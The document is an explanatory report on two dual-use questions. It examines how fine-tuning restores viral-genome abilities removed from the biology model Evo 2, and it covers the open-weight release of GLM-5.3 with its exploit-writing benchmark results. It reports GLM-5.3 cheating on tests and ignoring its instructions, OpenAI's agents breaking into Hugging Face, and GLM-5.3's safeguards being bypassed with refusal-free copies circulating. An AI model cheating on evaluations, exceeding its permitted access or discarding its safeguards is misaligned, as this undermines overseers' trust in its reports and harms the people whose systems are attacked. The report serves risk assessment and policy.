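Black and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning could restore the capabilities Evo 2 lost through the data exclusion. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version on the genomes of 110 harmful viruses that infect humans and held out 12 others for testing. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy on viruses that infect bacteria.

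The first measure was perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the model's average loss per letter. A model that assigns all four letters equal probability has a perplexity of 4, and one that always predicts the right letter with certainty has a perplexity of 1. The second measure was whether the model could pick out mutations that help the COVID-19 virus escape antibodies. None of the three versions had been trained on that virus. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

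| Version of Evo 2 | Perplexity on the 110 viruses | Perplexity on the 12 others | Picking out escape mutations |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 3.84 | 3.83 | About 0.5 |
| Retrained on viruses of bacteria | 3.73 | 3.73 | About 0.5 |
| Retrained on human viruses | 2.16 | 3.55 | 0.59 |

The released model was barely better than guessing, so the exclusion had worked. Retraining greatly improved its predictions for the 110 viruses, but those were the viruses it was retrained on. On the 12 unfamiliar viruses, its perplexity of 3.55 means it typically gave the correct letter a probability of about 28%, up from 26%. The difference from the control was not statistically significant, which the study's abstract does not mention. The retrained model's score of 0.59 on escape mutations is a clearer sign of some general knowledge of viruses, but EVEscape, a tool built for that task, scored 0.8.

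The experiment may have underestimated what an attacker could recover, because the researchers lacked the computing power to retrain the model on long sequences. They also tested only the retrained model's predictions. They did not have it write viral genomes, and they made no viruses.

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) got stronger results on some measures in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*. They retrained Evo 2 on data that included close relatives of a virus it had not seen. After less than an hour of retraining on a high-end chip, Evo 2 could predict that virus's genome about as well as harmless DNA from its original training. Retraining on more distant relatives, even for much longer, helped only a little in one family of viruses and made no significant difference in another.

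Wei, Che and colleagues also tested how well Evo 2 predicts the effects of mutations in human viruses. The correlation between its predictions and laboratory measurements rose from 0.03 to 0.16 after 29 chip-hours, which would cost a little over $100 at typical rental prices. That brought Evo 2 close to ESM-2, a protein model whose developers had not excluded viruses. The researchers add that this correlation is modest and that the abilities they measured can't readily be exploited.

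Some of this information was already in the released model. Without retraining it, the researchers read its internal activations, using a small set of laboratory measurements as a guide, and got a correlation of 0.16. Evo 2 had apparently learned something from other organisms that was relevant to viruses. But an ordinary language model with no training on genomes reached about two-thirds of that correlation by the same procedure, so much of the signal must have come from the measurements themselves.

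In March 2026, an AI engineer with no background in biology repeated the retest in a weekend with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black report in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that the work cost about $760 and that the agent never refused or asked about its purpose. Perplexity on unfamiliar viruses fell from 3.60 to 3.09, but with so few test viruses this result was also not statistically significant. The engineer knew how to train AI models and could use published training code that Black's team had lacked, so the trial does not show that a complete beginner could do it. Righetti and colleagues think the retrained model adds little risk at present, because other public models already do better at some of the tasks that matter for misuse.

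None of these studies tested whether a retrained Evo could design a working virus that infects humans. The Arc Institute has shown that this kind of design is possible for viruses that infect bacteria. According to The New York Times, the institute's researchers gave an Evo model extra training on one well-studied virus and about 15,000 of its relatives. The model then generated about 700,000 candidate genomes, and the team made 285 of them. Sixteen produced working viruses, some of which multiplied faster than the natural one. Oliver Crook, a protein chemist at Oxford, told the newspaper that the new viruses were still very similar to natural species. The model's original training had also included viruses of bacteria throughout, so the result does not show how well the same approach would work for the excluded viruses.

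### Why genomes are easier to put back than text

In the Deep Ignorance experiment, a filtered language model withstood about 10,000 steps of retraining on dangerous material, while Evo 2 recovered some abilities within 50 steps. The step counts are not directly comparable, because the models, the amount of data in each step and the tests all differ. The computing costs of retraining are much closer, at less than $100 for either that language model or the largest filtered protein model that Maiwald and colleagues trained.

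The larger difference is how easily an attacker can get the missing data. Someone who wants to retrain a filtered language model has to find and select suitable documents, which could cost far more than the computing. Viral genomes, however, are already sorted by species in public databases. Black and colleagues withheld their collection of viruses as a precaution, but Claude Code assembled a similar one from public sources.

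The amount of missing data is also small. Many viral genomes have only a few thousand letters, while the human genome has over three billion. Even if the 110 viruses averaged 100,000 letters each, which would be long for a virus, they would total 11 million letters, compared with the 305 million tokens of retraining text in Deep Ignorance.

Finally, training on animal and plant DNA already gives Evo 2 much of what it needs to model the excluded viruses. Viruses reproduce by using the machinery of the cells they infect, so their genes follow largely the same code as their hosts' genes. In Deep Ignorance, retraining on harmless articles did not restore the missing knowledge. Maiwald and colleagues, by contrast, found that retraining a filtered protein model only on measurements of non-viral proteins closed 63% of its original gap in predicting the effects of viral mutations.

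A model can infer only so much in this way. Wei, Che and colleagues saw little improvement across distant relatives, and when Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of viruses, their models did worse mainly on those families. Excluding a family therefore does make a model worse on that family, but only until somebody supplies the genomes.

Maiwald and colleagues' experiment could measure what share of the lost ability came back with retraining, which the tests of Evo 2 could not do because nobody has trained a version of Evo 2 that includes the excluded viruses. The protein models had unfiltered counterparts, and retraining the filtered models closed almost all of the gap. As in Deep Ignorance, filtering removed an ability that takes little training to restore, so it is a weak justification for releasing models of this kind. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological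 models* (2026), a summary of the experiment, mentions that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights.

### Controlling access to the data

If anyone with the data can undo the exclusion, an obvious next step is to restrict the data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield and Berke, 2026) proposes sorting pathogen data into five levels by how much they could contribute to dangerous abilities in an AI model. To use the most worrying new data, researchers would have to prove their identity and get their intended use approved. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) sets out the proposal in *Science*, and more than 100 researchers have endorsed the call for data controls. According to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), supporters want most biological data to stay open and compare the restrictions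 to those on sensitive health records.

The argument for this approach is that data are often much harder to produce than models. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, cost about $1 million to train and might now cost as little as $50,000. The public collection of protein structures it learned from cost about $12 billion and took decades to build. As AI agents make it easier to train models, a shortage of data may be one of the few obstacles left.

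These controls would not have prevented the retests of Evo 2, which used genomes already public. The proposal concerns new data, especially from experiments that link changes in a virus to changes in its behaviour, such as how easily it spreads. Its value depends on whether the most dangerous abilities require such data. Righetti and colleagues think these abilities may require it, but are uncertain. They add that an AI agent could also build new data sets from results scattered through published papers.

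Researchers who study outbreaks may need the same data urgently. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a post by a University of Virginia researcher who broadly supports the proposal, argues that the controls might have restricted many early studies of the COVID-19 virus. Moderna and BioNTech were using early data to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March 2020. Bloomfield and colleagues would let expert panels lift restrictions during an outbreak, but in January 2020 a panel would have had to decide before anyone knew how far the virus would spread. Even a short delay could have slowed the vaccines. Lifting restrictions automatically would avoid the delay, but it would give everyone access to data on a dangerous new virus.

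Broader restrictions would face stronger objections. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) calls restricting large swaths of biological data impractical and predicts that it would hinder research. In *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, Judd (2026) describes how American researchers already struggle to combine data that separate institutions hold in incompatible forms. Judd proposes managed access partly to make sharing easier, so controls do not always have to reduce access for legitimate users.

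Others would restrict access to the models. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) summarises a framework in which access to a biological AI tool would depend on how risky the tool is. The framework comes from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Righetti and colleagues want developers of the most powerful biological models to verify their users. Either plan would mean keeping the weights of the riskiest models private, which would end the kind of open release that let outsiders examine and improve Evo 2.

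For now, developers mostly decide for themselves. A policy that the US National Institutes of Health introduced in summer 2026 bars experiments that would make biological agents more harmful, but The New York Times reports that it prohibits computer-based work only if it involves an "entity of concern". Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins, who took part in the first retest, told the newspaper there is no agreed way to judge how dangerous an AI-designed virus is. More than 100 researchers have endorsed a commitment to test biological models for safety before release, but Righetti and colleagues cite an estimate that developers have tested fewer than 2.5% of these models before releasing them.

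## GLM-5.3: strong hacking ability released as open weights

Evo 2's developers left a dangerous subject out of its training data before they published the weights. In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu AI) published the weights of GLM-5.3, a general-purpose coding model that it already knew was good at hacking. On one demanding test, GLM-5.3 writes exploits nearly as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too risky to sell to everyone.

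### From announcement to download

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would publish the weights in about two weeks, after security assessments and more work on the safeguards. Selected partners got the model first. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly giving safety as its reason for delaying an open release.

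Z.ai said it screened risky requests, monitored the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. It also planned to reserve the most sensitive security functions for verified users. Of these measures, only the training carries over to downloaded copies of the model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people would modify or use the published model.

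The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August, according to Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026). The model has 753 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer. Cornelißen gives 217 gigabytes as the minimum for running it, which is little more than two bits per parameter and so must refer to a heavily compressed copy. Most hobbyists lack the hardware for this, but anyone who can rent a server could run it. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, at one point showed about 410,000 downloads in a month, along with 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones. Reports disagree about whether the model has the permissive MIT licence, but licence terms are unlikely to deter criminals.

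*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts the temporary guardrails in Z.ai's staged release with the permanent registration that Anthropic and OpenAI require for their most capable hacking models. Two weeks is also short for an outside assessment. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its results 20 days after the weights came out, and Anthropic published its own 12 days after that. The security firm Irregular and Japan's AI Safety Institute reported at the end of October. These findings could help people prepare for the model, but they came too late to affect the decision to release it.

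### In what sense the ability was "emergent"

Under the heading "Emergent Cyber Capability" in its model card, Z.ai says that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" as it scaled up post-training. Z.ai also says that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, which was released in June, and that every gain came from post-training.

This is more specific than anything Anthropic has published about Mythos Preview. Both GLM models started from the same pre-trained network, so differences in pre-training text cannot explain why the newer one hacks so much better. The later training must have either taught it new skills or made it much better at using what the base model had already learned.

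Accounts of that training differ in emphasis. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai trained the model in longer and more varied task environments, and that the company presents GLM-5.3 as a coding model, not a purpose-built security system. Axios reports that Z.ai specifically trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. Both accounts can be true, because a general coding model's training can include security exercises. But if Axios is right, the ability was not "emergent" in the sense that nobody trained for it.

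Z.ai's own test results leave a little more room for that reading in exploit writing than in finding flaws:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: triggering a known flaw | 77.2% | 84.5% | 80.0% | 78.1% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench: average partial-credit score | 24.4% | 54.4% | 32.2% | 40.0% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym: exploits in two hours, of 869 tasks | 29 | 105 | 36 | 80 | 181 |
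| ExploitGym: exploits in six hours | 39 | 130 | 70 | 120 | 247 |

(The model card labels the last column Fable 5, while Reuters attributes the same figures to Mythos 5. The two have identical weights. Fable 5's classifiers flagged nearly every ExploitBench attempt in Anthropic's tests, so the exploit scores almost certainly come from the model without them.)

According to Axios, GLM-5.3 practised finding flaws, but it improved most at exploiting them. Its skill at writing exploits may therefore be partly a side effect. However, practice in finding flaws involves triggering them, which is the first step in exploiting them. The same improvement in skill also raises scores more on tests that require many steps to go right, so the uneven gains do not prove that the model was never taught to write exploits.

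The claim that Z.ai did not predict GLM-5.3's hacking ability is true only in a weak sense. GLM-5.2 was already good at hacking. In July, CAISI rated its hacking ability as similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, so it was predictable that its successor would be good at hacking too. Z.ai was surprised by how fast the ability improved, but it has not published a forecast that would show how far off it was. Z.ai also welcomed the ability. According to KrASIA, co-founder Tang Jie advertised the model as "ready for cyber defense". Z.ai presumably didn't want criminals to have the ability, but the same is true of Anthropic and Mythos Preview.

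Z.ai probably trained a model on coding and some security work, expected it to improve at hacking, and got more improvement than it had planned for.

The shared base model also matters for assessing open weights. A tester who examined GLM-5.2 in June would have found that it rarely got far in writing an exploit, and the light retraining most testers do might not have changed that. Yet Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 from the same base and announced it two months later. OpenAI's estimate that retraining adds little to the hacking ability of gpt-oss may have been right for the methods OpenAI tried, but GLM-5.3 is a reason to doubt that such estimates hold for long. Few criminals have Z.ai's training tasks or computing power, but another AI company might, and it could publish the resulting model.

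### Four results from one benchmark

Four organisations have reported results for GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, the set of 41 repaired flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The figures seem inconsistent at first, because the model is well behind Anthropic's best in Z.ai's comparison but almost level in Anthropic's.

| Tester | What the tester counted | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Share of the 16 abilities shown in any of three runs | 54.4% | 78.0% for Mythos 5 |
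| CAISI | The same share, from the best of three tries | About 61% | |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | The same share, from one try | 52% | 33% for Opus 4.8 |
| Anthropic | Complete exploits | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview |

This is partly because the comparisons involve different Claude models. Z.ai used Mythos 5, released in June, and Anthropic used Mythos Preview, released in April. Mythos 5 is much stronger, with 132 complete exploits in the same number of attempts.

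The other part is that Z.ai's figure gives partial credit. It averages how far the model got on each flaw, so a model that reached 8 of the 16 abilities every time would score 50% without ever taking control of anything. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 32% in a test by the British and American institutes without completing any exploits. Anthropic's figure counts only complete exploits. GLM-5.3's partial-credit score is about 70% of Mythos 5's, but it completed only 38% as many exploits.

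Combining results from several runs also raises a score. If a model shows six abilities in each of three runs at the same flaw, but two of those runs each include an ability it showed in no other run, it gets credit for up to eight. Combining runs matters less here than partial credit, since the Japanese institute gave the model one try at each flaw and still got within about two points of Z.ai's figure.

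Anthropic's analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), cites CAISI's finding that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Anthropic sells models that compete with Z.ai's, so it had a reason to stress the danger of a free rival. On capability, the other results make this possible bias fairly unimportant. The Japanese score is close to what Z.ai claimed. The gap between 50 and 56 exploits is small enough to be chance, so "nearly matches" is a fair description of this test. The phrase would overstate GLM-5.3's performance on ExploitGym, where it completed 105 tasks in two hours and Mythos Preview completed 157 on a slightly larger set.

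The claim that GLM-5.3 beats Mythos 5 at CyberGym deserves less attention. The lead is about ten of 1,507 tasks and comes from a single run with no time limit, on a test where the best models already score near the maximum.

### A score that rose from 0.61 to 8.34

The Japanese institute almost reached the opposite conclusion. According to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report, GLM-5.3 at first averaged 0.61 points out of 16, while GLM-5.2 had scored 2.80.

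The testers found in the logs that on 32 of the 41 tasks the model had never called the tool that grades its code. An exploit earns nothing unless the model submits it. The model's reasoning was also missing from most of the record. The testers then changed three settings in the software that connects the model to the test. These settings control whether the model reasons and whether it can see its earlier reasoning. On the second try, GLM-5.3 submitted work on every task and averaged 8.34, while GLM-5.2 rose only to 3.37. Because the testers changed all three settings at once, they can't say which one mattered.

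The first result alone could have made the new model look nearly harmless. The institute warns that attackers can freely change an open model's tools and instructions, so one failed test proves little. It had reported on 2 October that advanced exploit writing had spread to open models only to a limited extent. That finding came from tests of GLM-5.2, although the weights of GLM-5.3 had already been public for five weeks.

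With the corrected settings, GLM-5.3 could run any code it chose through seven flaws and redirect the program through an eighth. Running any code is the highest tier, which Opus 4.8 reached once and GLM-5.2 never reached. All 41 tasks cost an estimated $679, or under $17 per task, and took about 74 hours.

These results do not mean that GLM-5.3 can take over an up-to-date browser. The test runs the JavaScript engine by itself, without the browser's sandbox. All the flaws are public, so the model may have seen write-ups of some of them in training. The grader checks that the code did something forbidden, but not whether it used the intended flaw.

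Old flaws are still dangerous to anyone who has not installed the fix, so a test built on such flaws is close to the real threat those people face.

### Network attacks and broken rules

Irregular instead tested whether the model could carry out an attack with several stages. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but it gives little indication of how reliably the model can complete those scenarios.

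In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored its instructions. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers the same evaluation. Cheating makes test scores harder to trust. In its own tests, Z.ai took precautions against it, such as limiting which websites the model could reach and deleting records of how the programs had been changed. Cheating also raises the risk of accidents like the break-in at Hugging Face, and nobody is monitoring all the copies of GLM-5.3.

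Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in between 64% and 100% of their simulated tests, and copies that did not refuse requests soon circulated, according to Le Fil IA (2026), a French AI news site. Anthropic adds that the same attempts all failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Its commercial interest matters more for this claim, because the comparison favours its own product. The attempts were simple, and Anthropic's own more persistent automated attacker had often got past Opus 4.8's safeguards earlier. The stronger point in Anthropic's favour is that it can improve its classifiers after such a failure.

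### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding an earlier closed model that scored about as well as the open one and counting the months between the two releases. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AISI, put the lag in hacking at 4 to 7 months. AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had shown a lag of 6 to 10 months.

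The range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks covering individual skills, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier. On AISI's 32-step network attack, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI puts less weight on the second comparison because it has fewer simulations than short tasks. AISI also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long job. CAISI noticed a similar weakness. GLM-5.2 did much worse than Opus 4.6 on software engineering problems that CAISI wrote itself, which no model could have seen in training.

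AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. The open models were also cheaper. On tasks that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 both always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, a month after GLM-5.2, and planned to publish the weights by the 27th. The joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, which only closed models had done before, beginning with Mythos Preview in April. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop any of these attempts.

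The same model gained full control through none of the 41 ExploitBench flaws, while the best closed models averaged 20. Like Opus 5, it got through a badly defended network despite being weak at writing exploits. The exploit tests may therefore understate how early open models could break into an organisation that installs every update promptly but is careless with its passwords.

AISI cautioned in July that its figures could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the jump Mythos Preview made. GLM-5.3 came close within weeks, and anyone could download it 143 days (just under five months) after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In May, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic had predicted that models at that level would be widely available in 6 to 12 months, which now looks too slow for exploit writing.

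Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a longer lag using a broader measure, Epoch AI's index of many security tests. GLM-5.3 scores where the best closed models stood 6 to 7 months earlier, which would put it at a level reached before Mythos Preview. The two estimates are compatible if GLM-5.3 is nearly as good as closed models on some exploit tests and further behind on others, as the ExploitGym results suggest. It is too early to say that the lag is shrinking steadily, because AISI and Epoch AI use different tests and a single strong release can move the estimate by months.

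### What a delay gains defenders

During the lag, defenders with access to the best closed models can look for flaws before attackers have similar models. Fasano and colleagues report that members of Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software.

After a flaw is found, somebody has to write a fix and users have to install it. Suppose a model finds 1,000 serious flaws and maintainers can repair 50 a week. Delaying the model's release by two weeks would let them repair 100, and delaying it by 20 weeks would let them repair all 1,000. If half the users take another month to install each update, even the longer delay would leave many of them exposed on release day. Speeding up repairs would then help as much as lengthening the delay. The example leaves out that attackers can learn from a published fix where the flaw was, and a model that is good at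 exploiting known flaws can use that information.

Z.ai could therefore achieve little of this in its own two weeks. Partners could examine the model and the company could strengthen its refusals, but the refusals were easy to remove. Most of the useful time came from Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview, which had been in place since April.

The Japanese institute suggests another use for such evaluations. Security teams already rank flaws by severity and by whether attackers are known to use them. The institute would add a record of which flaws a downloadable model has exploited in tests, so that a team could check first whether it runs the affected software. It has not tested whether this leads to better choices, and it warns against delaying a repair just because a model failed to exploit the flaw.

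### The dispute over the release

Z.ai argues that all defenders, including small teams and volunteer open-source maintainers, should have advanced security tools, and that a few closed companies should not decide who gets them. It reports finding 2,436 flaws, some about 40 years old, in 269 projects. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) describes 1,097 of the flaws as medium to high in severity, while Axios calls over 1,000 of them critical or high. The difference is considerable if the figure is meant to show how much good the model does. Z.ai also started Open Source Shield, a programme that audits selected projects and gives their maintainers access to a model.

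These flaws are good evidence that the ability is useful to defenders, but they do little to show that Z.ai had to publish the weights. The company announced the flaws two weeks before anyone could download GLM-5.3. It could have kept scanning projects and giving maintainers access without releasing the weights, much as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing.

Hugging Face's experience is a better argument for openness. When OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, guardrails on leading American models blocked its requests for help with the investigation, so the company turned to GLM-5.2, Axios reports. A defender can't wait for approval under an access programme during an attack. Defenders who run an open model also don't have to send evidence of the break-in to another company, and they can't lose access the way Fable 5 users did when Anthropic suspended that model in June. But Hugging Face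 used the older, weaker GLM-5.2, so its experience doesn't show that defenders need GLM-5.3's stronger exploit-writing ability.

Critics told Reuters that safeguards are harder to enforce once people can alter a model or combine it with other tools. Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open models with hacking skills near the state of the art. OpenAI competes with Z.ai, but Z.ai made much the same point about its own model. The company wrote, in a passage that traeai reproduces, that the new capabilities "create clear dual-use risks" and gave this as its reason for releasing the model in stages.

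Attackers have begun to use such tools. The Japanese institute mentions a report that intruders installed an open-weight model on cloud machines they had taken over. This spares them the cost of hardware, one of the main obstacles to running a model of this size. Anthropic found that a lighter version of GLM-5.3 built a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40, according to Le Fil IA's summary of an article in The Decoder. None of the testers has measured how much harm the release has caused, or how many break-ins defenders have prevented with the model.

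OpenAI defended releasing gpt-oss, and Thinking Machines defended releasing Inkling, by arguing that attackers could already download something about as dangerous. Z.ai could not easily make that argument for GLM-5.3, because it completed several ExploitBench exploits and the best open models in published tests before 28 August had completed none. Its release therefore has to be justified by the benefit to defenders. The next developer to release an equally capable open model can make the argument more easily, because it can point to GLM-5.3.
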